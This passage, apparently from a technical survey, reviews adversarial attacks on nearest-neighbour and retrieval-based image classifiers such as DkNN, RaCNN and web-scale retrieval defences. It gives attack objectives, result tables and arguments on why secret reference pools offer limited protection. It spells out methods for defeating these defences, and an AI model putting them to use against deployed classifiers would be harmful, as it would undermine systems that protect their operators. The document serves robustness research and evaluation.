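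The attacker first chooses a wrong class to aim for, normally the one whose average image is closest to x. From that class, the attacker takes the m training images x₁ to x_m whose first-layer embeddings are closest to that of x. In the experiments, m and k were both 75.

The next step is to describe what these images have to do. A reference gets a vote at layer λ if it is closer to the input than some threshold η_λ, the distance to the k-th neighbour. How much closer makes no difference. The attacker would therefore like to count the chosen references that lie outside the threshold and reduce that number, but a count has no useful gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner replace it with a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−4u)), which rises smoothly from 0 for references well inside the threshold to 1 for those well outside. Summing over references and layers gives the attack:

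minimise Σᵢ Σ_λ wᵢ · σ( ‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖₂ − η_λ ) over δ, with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

The pixels must also stay in their legal range. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a reference of the target class and −1 for any other, so the attack can move the input towards some references and away from others. In these experiments every chosen reference came from the target class, so all the weights were 1.

The sigmoid concentrates the attack on references that are close to getting a vote. Its slope is 1 at the threshold and about 0.07 one unit outside it, so a distant reference has little effect on the next step. The threshold should change as the attack alters the image, but updating it would require searching the training set again at every step. Sitawarin and Wagner instead fixed it in advance, using the average distance from a training image to its k-th neighbour, and ran 400 gradient steps.

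The experiment used MNIST with k = 75 and 60,000 reference images. Of the test images, 750 were used for calibration and the remaining 9,250 for testing. DkNN classified 98.83% of the clean images correctly. The table compares the new attack with the guide-image attack. Distortion is the mean ℓ2 norm of the successful perturbations.

| Constraint | Attack | Accuracy left | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
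| ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | Guide image | 88.91% | 2.660 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | Smooth vote | 17.44% | 3.476 |
| ℓ2, size penalised but not capped | Guide image | 16.02% | 3.459 |
| ℓ2, size penalised but not capped | Smooth vote | 0.00% | 2.164 |
| ℓ2, held to about 3.476 | Guide image | 50.04% | 3.435 |
| ℓ2, held to about 3.476 | Smooth vote | 0.59% | 3.375 |

Both attackers had the same references, the same weights and, in the first two rows, the same budget. The 71-point difference between 88.91% and 17.44% comes entirely from the design of the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the guide-image attack had originally fooled DkNN on only a fifth of the images, while the smooth-vote attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero.

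Sitawarin and Wagner also checked which classes the attacked images' neighbours came from. In the first layer, most still came from the correct class. In the later layers, most came from the wrong class, and in the last layer almost all did, which was enough to change the result. Papernot and McDaniel were therefore right that neighbours in the early layers are hard to change, but DkNN adds up the votes from all layers, so an attacker can succeed without changing most of the first layer's neighbours.

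### What credibility scores could still detect

A wrong label does less harm if the system flags it as doubtful, and Papernot and McDaniel put more weight on credibility than on accuracy. Most images from the smooth-vote attack had a credibility below 0.1, whereas about 55% of clean images scored above 0.9, so a defender could reject every image below 0.1.

This rule reduces accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, a large loss on a task as easy as MNIST. It also accepts 28% of the adversarial images made with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those made with 0.3. These figures favour the defence, because Sitawarin and Wagner designed the attack to keep changes small rather than to raise credibility. When they allowed an ℓ2 change of about 3.4 and kept the same objective, mean credibility rose to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean images.

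A year later, in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) did aim for credibility, and DkNN performed better. They accepted an adversarial image only when nearly all its neighbours belonged to the wrong class. Reaching a credibility of at least 0.275 required a mean ℓ2 change of 3.39, and reaching the maximum of 1 required 4.03. Changes of this size are plainly visible on a digit and begin to turn it into the wrong digit. They concluded that credibility might be a good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove this wrong.

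### Comparing DkNN with its own base model

The fall to 17.44% shows that the first evaluation was wrong, but it doesn't show whether the references help. To test that, the 2020 paper attacks the bare network as well, and uses a stronger attack on the neighbour vote.

The new version replaces the sigmoid with a hinge, which is zero when a reference is on the desired side of the threshold and otherwise grows steadily with its distance from the threshold, so a faraway reference still influences the attack. It recomputes the threshold and the chosen references as the image moves. Half of the chosen references come from the correct class, and the attack moves the image away from these. It starts from several nearby images of wrong classes as well as from x, because an attack that starts only from x can get stuck. For a plain nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST pixels with k = 5, the mean change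 needed to fool it fell from 3.32 to 2.19, so the 2019 attack had overstated its robustness by about 50%.

The paper measures robustness by the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier, over 100 images that it originally classifies correctly, so a higher mean indicates a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.397 | 2.826 |
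| DkNN | 1.754 | 2.463 |
| Neighbours at one late layer only | 1.518 | 2.299 |
| Method of Dubey and colleagues, rebuilt for MNIST | 1.261 | 2.398 |

With DkNN, an attacker who knows every reference must still change an image about 26% more to fool an ordinary network, but 13% less to fool an adversarially trained one. A defender who already has an adversarially trained network would therefore do better without DkNN, at least on this measure. Adversarial training alone also helps far more than DkNN alone.

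The 26% gain may be too high. Sitawarin and Wagner used the CW attack on the networks and their own attack on the votes, and each finds only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the classifier. For nearest neighbours on pixels with k = 1, where an exact method can find the true minimum, their attack overshot it by 11%. If it overshot by the same amount on DkNN and the CW attack did not overshoot, the gain would be about 13%. The loss on the hardened network doesn't have this problem, because a better attack on DkNN would only increase it.

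### Two later ways to imitate the vote

An attacker can also train a small network to predict from an embedding how the k neighbours' votes will divide among the classes, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) did in *AdvKNN*. Because this network is differentiable, the attacker can attach it to the original one and run BIM through both. The training set and k affect the attack through the vote shares that the small network learns to reproduce. Li and colleagues train it mainly on the whole distribution of votes because DkNN adds up distributions across layers, and because the winning label alone would not show how close the vote was.

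With this addition, BIM reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 5.97% in the paper's results table. Elsewhere Li and colleagues give the figure as 5.71% and compare it with Sitawarin and Wagner's 17.44%. But Li and colleagues took their attack settings from Papernot and McDaniel, whose budget was 0.25 rather than 0.2, so the two results are apparently not directly comparable. A better comparison is with BIM run against the bare network at the same settings, which leaves DkNN with 16.8% accuracy. About 11 points of DkNN's accuracy had therefore depended on the attacker ignoring the vote. On SVHN, modelling the vote lowered accuracy by about 8 points, from 17.90% to 10.23%. The adversarial images were also harder to filter by credibility, which averaged 0.46 at a mean ℓ2 change of 3.0. Rejecting every image below 0.5 would have discarded 47.54% of clean images.

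Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, went back to measuring distances to actual references, but compared all the classes at once. ASK stands for adversarial soft k-nearest neighbours. For each class c, the attacker finds the K references closest to x and averages their similarity to the attacked image at the chosen layer. Dividing this average by a constant τ and taking the exponential gives a class score S_c. With y as the correct class, the loss is

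L = −log( S_y / Σ_c S_c )

and the attacker raises it with PGD. Suppose there are two classes, with average similarities of 0.90 for the correct one and 0.84 for the other, and τ is 0.03. The correct class has 88% of the total score and the loss is 0.13. If the attack makes the similarities equal, the share falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. The quantity resembles the loss of an ordinary classifier, so the attack can use the usual tools. It also has no need to commit itself to one wrong class at the start.

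Wang and colleagues ran the tests on colour photographs from CIFAR-10 instead of digits. They used an adversarially trained network, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, K = 5 and references from two of the network's five blocks of layers. The table gives DkNN's accuracy under each attack. In the last column, the attacker drew the wrong-class references at random from the pool instead of searching for the nearest.

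| Layers that vote | Smooth vote (2019) | AdvKNN | ASK, nearest references | ASK, random references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| Both | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% | 49.4% |

The comparison with the older attacks may be somewhat unfair, since every attack had 20 steps and Sitawarin and Wagner had used 400. This doesn't affect the last two columns. Choosing the nearest references lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 11.3 points compared with random ones, so the choice of references matters. But ASK with random references still beat both older attacks, so a tester may learn more from a strong attack with rough knowledge of the references than from a weak one with perfect knowledge.

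Wang and colleagues also report "grey-box" results, in which the attacker still has the weights and all the references and lacks only K or the choice of layers. Hiding the layers helps if the attacker guesses wrong. When the votes come from block 4, accuracy is 55.2% if the attack targets block 3 and 36.7% if it targets block 4. But an attacker who targets both blocks cuts accuracy to 37.1%. Against that attacker, hiding the choice of layers therefore preserves less than half a point of accuracy, or 3.5 points when the votes come from block 3.

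### How much of the gain belongs to the references

The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 31.65% under PGD at the same budget. DkNN on the same network kept between 35.1% and 41.0% under the ASK attack, which suggests a gain of 3 to 9 points, in contrast to the loss on MNIST. This gain may be overstated, because PGD and the ASK attack may not be equally close to the best possible attack, and because Wang and colleagues chose blocks 3 and 4 for having the highest robust accuracy. Running the ASK attack for 100 steps lowered the block 4 figure only from 36.7% to 35.96%, so extra steps alone won't remove the gain. A useful further check would be to test DkNN on images made by running PGD against the network, since this kind of attack exposed the weakness of the first evaluation on MNIST.

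The same paper proposes a defence, ASK-Defense, which trains the network for the nearest-neighbour vote. Training makes two adversarial versions of each image, one that raises the ordinary loss and one that raises the ASK loss, and adjusts the weights to lower both. The theoretical argument is that a low ASK loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information (a measure of how much one thing reveals about another) between the attacked image and the references of its true class. However, an attacker who raises the loss does not necessarily reduce this information.

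ASK-Defense raised DkNN's accuracy under the ASK attack from 36.7% to 43.6%, with votes at block 4. It would be easy to compare the 43.6% with the original network's 31.65% and credit the references with 12 points. But the base model has to be the same network, trained in the same way, without the vote, and ASK-Defense had raised that network's own accuracy under PGD to 40.36%. Most of the improvement is therefore in the weights:

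| Dataset and training | Network alone, PGD | DkNN at block 4, ASK attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 31.65% | 36.7% | 5.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, ASK-Defense | 40.36% | 43.6% | 3.2 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 19.6% | 26.7% | 7.1 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ASK-Defense | 29.9% | 30.6% | 0.7 points |

On both datasets, the better-trained network gains less from the vote. On the ImageNet classes, whose photographs are larger, a defender could drop the references and lose less than a point.

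### Large pretrained encoders

All of these experiments use small networks trained on the same images that serve as references. A defender today could instead use a large pretrained encoder, such as DINOv2, and store its embeddings of any labelled collection. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no attack on such a nearest-neighbour classifier, so whether the vote adds anything there is an open question.

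Related results suggest that the embeddings would give little protection. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that a white-box attack aimed at no particular task easily pushed DINOv2 embeddings until they were nearly at right angles to the originals, and that classification and segmentation then failed completely. A search by angle would probably return the wrong neighbours for such an embedding, although the attack was not designed to win a vote. The paper's remedy, extra learned inputs to the network, was tested only against attacks computed without those inputs, because the paper assumes that the defender keeps them secret. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests an attacked DINOv2 on image retrieval, among other tasks, but retrieval scores don't directly measure voting.

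A hardened encoder would be a better starting point. A neighbour search depends on the encoder's similarity measure, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) studies this measure in CLIP and DINO encoders before and after adversarial fine-tuning. On unattacked images, fine-tuning improved the CLIP encoders' agreement with human judgements of similarity by 3 to 7 points. Adding a vote on top of such an encoder might help, as it seemed to on CIFAR-10, or hurt, as it did on MNIST, and we can't predict which from either result. To find out, a tester would have to attack the vote with a loss like ASK's, and attack an ordinary classifier on the same encoder at the same budget.

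## Testing with a partial or substitute copy of the references

In practice, an attacker may have only part of a defender's reference pool, or only a collection of similar pictures. Two retrieval defences rely on the attacker not having the full pool. Zhao and Cho assumed that the attacker could not see their stored images, although for two of their three datasets those images were a public training set. Dubey and colleagues stored so many web photographs that an attacker could hardly gather the same ones, then measured how well the defence worked when the attacker had some of them.

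### How RaCNN uses its neighbours

The retrieval-augmented convolutional neural network (RaCNN), which Zhao and Cho, in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (2019), describe in its fullest form, never classifies the embedding of the input itself. A fixed network φ′, the retrieval encoder, embeds the input x, and a search engine returns the K stored images x₁ to x_K with the closest embeddings. A second network φ then embeds the input and its neighbours, and a trained matrix U scores how well each neighbour matches:

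β_k = φ(x_k)ᵀ U φ(x)

α_k = exp(β_k) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ)

The weights α_k are positive and add up to 1. The final classifier g sees only the weighted average of the neighbours' embeddings:

P(x) = Σ_k α_k φ(x_k)

All the points that such averages can reach form the convex hull of the neighbours. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle between them. Zhao and Cho treat the hull as a local approximation to the data manifold, so P(x) acts as a projection of the input onto it. Finding the closest point in the hull exactly would take too much computation, so they use the learned weights instead.

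An attacker can change P(x) through the weights or through the choice of neighbours. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the three neighbours are at 1, 2 and 6, and g changes its label at 3. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted average is 1.69. An attacker who reverses the scores moves the average to 4.57, which changes the label without replacing any neighbours. If the neighbours are at 1, 2 and 2.5 instead, the average cannot exceed 2.5 whatever the weights, so the attacker has to make the search return different images.

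Zhao and Cho add a training step called local mixup to make g behave more predictably between the stored images. It mixes the neighbours' embeddings using random weights and trains g to return the same mixture of their labels. If neighbours labelled "cat" receive 70% of the weight and neighbours labelled "dog" 30%, the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Unlike standard mixup, which blends any two training images, local mixup blends only neighbours.

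The defence lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a plain network scored 85.15% and RaCNN scored 72.57% with five neighbours, 79.52% with ten, and 80.80% with ten neighbours and local mixup.

### The S1 and S2 attackers

Zhao and Cho tested RaCNN against two attackers. In scenario S1, the direct attack, the attacker has the whole system except the retrieval part. In S2, the retrieval attack, the attacker also has the retrieval encoder φ′ and g′, the classification layers that Zhao and Cho trained with φ′ and then removed. They thought S2 was unlikely in practice but tested it to see whether an attacker could disrupt the search.

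Most of the S1 results appear as graphs. The exception is a test with PGD on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ℓ2 length of the change could be up to 6% of the image's. A plain network classified 3.1% of the attacked images correctly, and RaCNN classified 25.9% correctly. RaCNN's accuracy rose to 28.4% when it retrieved more neighbours than needed and used a random selection of them. On clean images, the plain network scored 69.5% and RaCNN 60.2%.

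The next table gives S2 results at the largest budget that Zhao and Cho tabulate for each attack. RaCNN uses ten neighbours and local mixup. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five most likely labels. Iterative FGSM takes several small FGSM steps, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The budgets differ between attacks, so the two models can be compared only within a column.

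| Dataset | Model | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 85.15% | 4.22% | 2.59% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaCNN | 80.80% | 33.47% | 54.36% | 71.26% |
| SVHN | Plain network | 95.48% | 21.61% | 11.17% | 4.28% |
| SVHN | RaCNN | 92.49% | 43.49% | 65.50% | 84.10% |
| ImageNet (top-5) | Plain network | 88.98% | 11.65% | 1.82% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet (top-5) | RaCNN | 77.68% | 14.70% | 17.67% | 35.71% |

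The defence did worst against FGSM on ImageNet, even at a smaller budget than the table shows. Zhao and Cho measure these budgets by the mean squared change per pixel value, relative to the squared pixel range. At a budget of 0.0001, FGSM changes each value by about 1% of the range, or 2.5 levels out of 255. This cut RaCNN's top-5 accuracy from 77.68% to 20.17%. (The paper's text gives the result as 0.20, apparently the same number written as a fraction.) The plain network's accuracy was 15% at this budget, so retrieval added only about 5 points under attack. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 points.

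In these experiments, the S2 attacker raised the classification loss of g′(φ′(x)), an ordinary network that does not use stored images, and never tried to change which images the search returned. On ImageNet, this network was the pretrained ResNet-18 from which Zhao and Cho built RaCNN, so the attack was in effect oblivious. Any disruption of the search was a side effect of changing the embedding, which also serves as the search key.

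DeepFool is a weak test of RaCNN. On CIFAR-10, RaCNN's accuracy fell only from 73.63% to 71.26% as the permitted change grew eightfold, and on ImageNet it stayed at about 35.7% as the permitted change quadrupled. DeepFool stops once it has fooled the plain network, so permitting a larger change makes little difference. Its images lie just past the plain network's decision boundary, like the CW images that DkNN classified correctly.

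On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Zhao and Cho found that S2 damaged RaCNN much less than S1 did, although the S2 attacker had more information. This also suggests that the S2 attack was weak. On ImageNet, S2 was sometimes more effective than S1. This may be because Zhao and Cho used the same encoder for both jobs there (φ = φ′), so a change that fooled one part of the system also affected the other. Sharing the encoder also means that an S1 attacker on ImageNet, who has φ, already has the retrieval encoder's weights.

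It also isn't entirely clear what the S1 attacker lacked. To compute how P(x) responds to a change in x, an attacker needs the neighbours' embeddings as well as the derivatives of the weights. Zhao and Cho don't explain how an attacker without the stored images would get those embeddings. If their software used the real neighbours and only ignored how the search results would change with x, the S1 attacker effectively had the current references. If it used something else, the 25.9% applies to a much less informed attacker.

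### When the hidden images are a public dataset

Zhao and Cho describe the stored images and the engine that indexes them as "hidden" from the outside world. But for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the stored images were the original training set, and for SVHN they were the 531,000 extra images that come with the dataset. Anyone who reads the paper can therefore get all the stored images, and an attacker who also has φ′ can run nearly the same search.

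No attacker in these experiments had both the reference images and the neighbour search. An attacker who knew the pool would compute P(x) with the real neighbours, change the pixels to raise the loss of g, and repeat the search as the image changed. If all the neighbours belonged to the true class, the attacker would add a term that pulled the embedding towards stored images of another class, as attacks on nearest-neighbour voting do.

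RaCNN might well withstand some of this. When Zhao and Cho looked at the neighbours of attacked images, most still belonged to the right class or a similar one, and they concluded that RaCNN is robust largely because small changes do not much affect the search. But the attacks they used had no term for changing the neighbours. They also say that the search adds robustness because it is not differentiable, and in their 2018 preprint they present this as a belief about white-box attacks in particular. The attacks on DkNN overcame an obstacle of this kind, gradient masking, by using a smooth substitute for the search.

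RaCNN gained 22.8 points under PGD on ImageNet. All, part or none of that gain may remain when the attacker knows the reference pool. We can't tell which without a measurement against such an attacker or a clear account of S1, and we have neither.

### Fifty neighbours from the web

The defence of Dubey and colleagues uses an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, without retraining it, and a large store of photographs. For each input, it finds the 50 photographs whose embeddings are closest to the input's, averages the class probabilities that the classifier assigns to them, and returns the most likely class. The stored photographs need no labels, and the system can compute their probabilities in advance. The attacked image affects only which photographs the search returns.

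Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 classes, and the classifier is unsure about them. Dubey and colleagues therefore tried weighting the neighbours by confidence. Their best formula sorts a neighbour's probabilities from highest to lowest, s₁, s₂ and so on, and gives it the weight

w = (s₁ − s₂)³ + (s₁ − s₃)³ + … + (s₁ − s₂₁)³

If the top probability is 0.9 and the rest is spread evenly over the other classes, w is about 14.6. If the top probability is only 0.1, w is about 0.02, so the confident neighbour counts more than 700 times as much.

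They first tested the defence with ten-step PGD attacks designed without regard to it. The budget was 0.06 in normalised ℓ2, so the ℓ2 norm of the change could be up to 6% of the image's. For a photograph whose pixel values have a root mean square of half the scale, this allows a typical change of nearly 8 levels out of 255. The attacker computed the change on the same ResNet-50 that the defence used in their grey-box setting, and on a ResNet-18 in their black-box setting.

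| Stored images | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50 alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| YFCC-100M, 100 million public Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion social-media images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion social-media images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

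The best figures, 46.2% and 58.7%, came from the billion images with hashtags that matched ImageNet classes. The far larger random collection of 50 billion images did slightly worse, but it used more heavily compressed embeddings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of relevance. At equal sizes, choosing images by hashtag raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Accuracy also rose by a roughly constant number of points each time the collection doubled. One rival defence, image quilting, which replaces small patches of the input with patches from clean images, did better in the black-box test, at 61.8%.

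The 42.4-point gain in the grey-box test is large, but it was measured against an oblivious attacker, who has the classifier and knows nothing of the search.

### Two attacks that take the search into account

Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks for an attacker who knows about the search and has a database to simulate it. Both attacks find the 50 nearest neighbours of the clean image in the attacker's own database, then take ten steps with these neighbours fixed. Below, h is the classifier, f is the embedding network, and each sum runs over the neighbours x′.

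The prediction attack, PGD-PR, adds the neighbours' losses to the usual attack on the input, with γ set to 0.05:

x* = x + ε · sign[ ∇ₓ L(h(x), y) + γ Σ ∇ₓ′ L(h(x′), y) ]

The feature-space attack, PGD-FS, leaves the classifier alone and works on distances between embeddings:

x* = x + ε · sign[ Σ ∇ₓ′ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² ]

Both formulas take gradients with respect to the neighbour x′, although the attacker can change only the input x. In PGD-PR, the extra term is indirect because the loss on a fixed neighbour doesn't depend on the input. The attack computes a change that would make the classifier mislabel the neighbour, then applies that change to the input. But the defence classifies the neighbour's clean photograph, without the change. The extra term may still help if a pattern that fools the classifier on similar photographs also moves the input's embedding, but the formula doesn't optimise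 for this.

For PGD-FS, the printed gradient would probably work against the attacker. Suppose the embedding is a position on a line, with the input at 0 and a neighbour at 3, so the squared distance is 9. The derivative with respect to the neighbour is +6, because moving the neighbour to the right increases the distance. Moving the input in that direction brings it closer to the neighbour. The derivative with respect to the input is −6, which moves the input away. A real embedding network is not linear, but an image and its close neighbours should behave in much the same way. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes PGD-FS as maximising the difference between the features, which is presumably what Dubey and colleagues intended. Since they report that the attack worked, the formula may contain a misprint that was not in their code.

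In the full-knowledge test, the attacker used the defender's own billion images and had the weights of both the classifier and the embedding network. The search is close to deterministic, so this is effectively a known-draw attacker. Dubey and colleagues plot the results without listing the values, but they describe the remaining robustness as "limited" and say their defences "break" in this setting. A large part of the 42.4 points therefore seems to depend on what the attacker doesn't know, though measuring exactly how much would require the underlying numbers and an informed attack at the same budget.

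### Less of the database, or a different one

Two further experiments used PGD-FS to test attackers with partial knowledge of the references. The defender had 500 million images with relevant hashtags, and the attacker again had all the weights.

In one experiment, Dubey and colleagues gave the attacker random subsets of the defender's images, varying in size. Accuracy fell as the subset grew. An attacker with a tenth of the images would hold, on average, only 5 of the 50 neighbours that the defence retrieves for a clean image. The attacker's simulation would fill the other 45 places with more distant images that the defence would not retrieve.

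The other experiment fixed both databases at 500 million images and varied how many images they shared. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was limited. Dubey and colleagues conclude that obscuring the data can be a practical defence. They accept that it is insecure against an attacker with full knowledge, but argue that an attacker would find it hard to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images.

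The conclusion depends on the overlap experiment, because an attacker without access to the pool can make a database larger but can't choose to make it overlap. The result is surprising if PGD-FS works as intended. Write μ for the average embedding of the attacker's K fixed neighbours. Then

Σ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² = K · ‖f(x) − μ‖² + a term that does not depend on x

The attack therefore uses only the average of the neighbours. If two databases are independent samples from the same source, the averages of 50 neighbours from each should be similar, and so should the attacks. An attacker who has such a substitute database but none of the defender's images should do nearly as well as one who has all of them.

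Dubey and colleagues found something quite different, for which there are several possible reasons. The images outside the overlap may have come from a different kind of source (the paper does not specify it). The code may have followed the printed formula after all, in which case the attack depends on the details of each neighbour and not just their average. Or the web collection may contain a few near-copies of some test images, which dominate the search and exist in only one of the databases. Each reason would imply something different about the defence. For example, if near-copies explain the result, the defence would protect well-photographed objects and do much less for everything else.

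### Whether stronger attacks would transfer

Even without these doubts, the low-overlap result would be an upper bound from a weak attack. The attack used only ten steps, while Sitawarin and Wagner used 400 for their first attack on DkNN. Neighbours chosen at the clean image become less relevant as the embedding moves. PGD-FS also only pushes the embedding away from where it started, without choosing a wrong class to move towards, so an image's embedding can move some distance and still have neighbours of the right class.

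A stronger attacker with a substitute pool would pull the embedding towards images of a chosen wrong class, push it away from those of the true class, and repeat the search every few steps. The attacker would draw a different part of the pool at each step to avoid a perturbation that works only for particular references. The attacker could also hold out half of the pool and use it to check the result without sending any queries. If the label changes when the held-out images serve as references, it may well change with the defender's images too. The ASK attack worked well even with randomly chosen references, which supports this approach.

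An attacker may not need a pool. PGD-FS could replace μ with the embedding of the clean image, starting from a random point nearby because the gradient at the clean image is zero. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* uses the same objective in its training method, FARE. FARE repeatedly searches for the change to an image that moves its embedding furthest from the original, then adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. The search needs only the image and the encoder.

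Related work suggests that such attacks can disrupt a search through images that the attacker has never seen. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) attacked public encoders using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as surrogate data, then tested retrieval on two other datasets, one of them a collection of traffic signs. It reports that the attack succeeded without knowledge of the data used to train the encoder or the data being searched. It measured the search's precision, so the results don't show how often 50 neighbours with confidence weights would outvote the true class. They are still direct evidence against assuming that an attack needs the defender's images.

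A tester could settle much of this by adding the attack without a pool to the overlap experiment. If that attack reduced accuracy as much as PGD-FS does with no shared images, the substitute database would have contributed nothing, and the low-overlap figure would reflect poor use of the data rather than a benefit of secrecy. If a substitute pool made the attack much stronger even with no overlap, the defender would have to worry about anyone who can collect similar photographs.

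### A secret sample from a public distribution

The general argument against relying on a hidden pool is statistical. The nearest neighbours' vote estimates which classes are common in one region of the embedding space. Anyone who samples from the same source estimates the same quantity, and the particular images they draw affect the result only through sampling error.

Suppose there are two classes, each neighbour has one vote, and an attacked image leaves the true class with 30% of the vote among 50 neighbours from the attacker's own collection. The difference in this share between two independent samples of this kind has a standard deviation of about 9 points. The true class would need a share more than 20 points higher to win in the defender's pool, which would happen in under 2% of cases. The real chance is greater because the attacker chose this perturbation for working well on these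 images, but testing it on images kept aside would correct for that. Confidence weights also increase the variation, since a few neighbours can then account for most of the vote.

The attacker's collection can also be considerably smaller. If images are spread evenly over d dimensions, keeping a tenth of them multiplies the distance to the nearest ones by 10^(1/d). The distance grows by 26% for 10 dimensions and 12% for 20, the range that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for a class of CIFAR-10. A more varied class has more dimensions, so the increase is smaller. These figures are rough because real embeddings aren't evenly spread, but they suggest that an attacker with a tenth as many images can locate the same region only slightly less precisely.

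A larger reference pool makes the defence more accurate, but it also makes the vote depend less on which images are in the pool, so an attacker can imitate the vote more easily with other images from the same source. Keeping the pool secret protects the defence most when the pool is small and unusual, which is also when retrieval works worst.

This argument assumes that the attacker can sample from the defender's distribution and has the embedding network, as in all of these experiments. It does not apply to a hospital that keeps its own scans or a factory that photographs its own parts, because outsiders may have no comparable images. A private pool may protect these defenders considerably. To test them, the substitute-pool attacker should have the nearest public equivalent, such as scans from another hospital.

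### What a comparable database would cost

Dubey and colleagues reply that collecting images on this scale is difficult. Their defence would still have value if it only made attacks harder. An outsider would struggle to obtain the same 500 million images, but if the statistical argument is right, the attacker needs only comparable images, which are much easier to find.

Dubey and colleagues reduce most of their embeddings to 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, 500 million embeddings of that size take up 512 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Downloading and embedding that many photographs takes more resources than storing the results. Public lists of images help. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* starts its encoders from models trained on LAION-2B, a published list of about two billion captioned web images.

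The attacker also needs fewer images than the defender, whose pool has to cover every input that may arrive. The attacker needs only the neighbourhood of the picture under attack and perhaps that of one wrong class. A pool of 500 million images spread evenly over 1,000 classes has 500,000 per class, and by the rough calculation above, 50,000 would give neighbours only slightly further away. An attacker could collect that many pictures of dogs without a large company's resources. Attacking every class would cost far more, so the economic argument is stronger for a system that faces many different attacks than for one valuable target.

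A large pool might also be harder to keep secret than it appears. *ImageAuditor* (2026) tries to infer whether a given picture is in the database of a system that retrieves images to help generate its output, and finds that the size of the database has only a minor effect on its success. This result may not carry over to classifiers, because their answers reveal much less than a generator's output.

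Dubey and colleagues also make an argument for the defence that does not depend on secrecy. The errors on attacked ImageNet images were often between similar classes, such as golden retriever and labrador. Someone who wants a filter to accept an objectionable picture must get it mistaken for something much less similar, so counting every wrong label overstates the attacker's success. However, the attacks in these experiments did not aim for a distant class, and the size of the overstatement is unknown. The research on robust CLIP encoders included a test closer to this case, in which the attacker tried to make unsafe images pass as safe in a detector that compares them with stored images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the detector with an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder kept 75% accuracy, while those with other encoders kept less than 40%. On clean images, the fine-tuned version was nearly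 as accurate as standard CLIP. Changing the encoder can therefore help a lot against this kind of attack, and the improvement does not rely on hiding the stored images.

### Later assessments

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) judges the web-scale defence ineffective once the attacker knows about the defence "or the database used". This treats knowing the defence and knowing its database as the same level of knowledge. In the overlap experiment, the attacker knew the method, the weights and a great many similar images, and the defence still had some effect. The review suggests, more plausibly, that an attacker could build a substitute database and that the defence may inherit the weaknesses of nearest-neighbour voting.

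The closest thing to a replication is Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST version. When the attacker knew the references, it was easier to fool than the network alone, so the surviving gain was negative. But its reference pool was thousands of times smaller than the one in the overlap experiment, so the test cannot show what happens at web scale.

A limited search found no independent test of either defence at its original scale. For the largest collections, an outsider would have to gather the images first, but YFCC-100M is public, and Dubey and colleagues report 30.9% for it in the grey-box setting, which testers could compare with their own results. They could then split YFCC-100M at random, giving half to the defender and half to the attacker, so that the two pools come from the same source but share no images. A strong attack in this setup would directly measure how much protection a secret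 sample gives.

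## Testing references drawn at random for each prediction

A defender who can't keep the reference pool secret can still hide which of its images the system will use next. RobustQuote (Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima, 2025) draws its references only after the attacker has submitted an image. In the published tests, it beat the next best defence by up to 12 points when the attacker didn't know which references would be drawn, and did about as well as an ordinary hardened network when the attacker knew. But no published attack has properly used the pool to prepare for a draw that the attacker can't predict.

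### How RobustQuote rebuilds the class token

RobustQuote is a block that developers insert into a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and the network uses it to determine the final label. A perturbation that reaches the class token can therefore directly affect the label, which RobustQuote is meant to prevent.

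The reference pool is the training set, sorted by class. On CIFAR-10 this gives about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and the system draws one image per class. The references pass through the same layers as the input, so each has a class token of its own. At the block, the system discards the input's class token x and builds a new one from the references' class tokens r_c:

s_c = Q(x) · K(r_c) / √D

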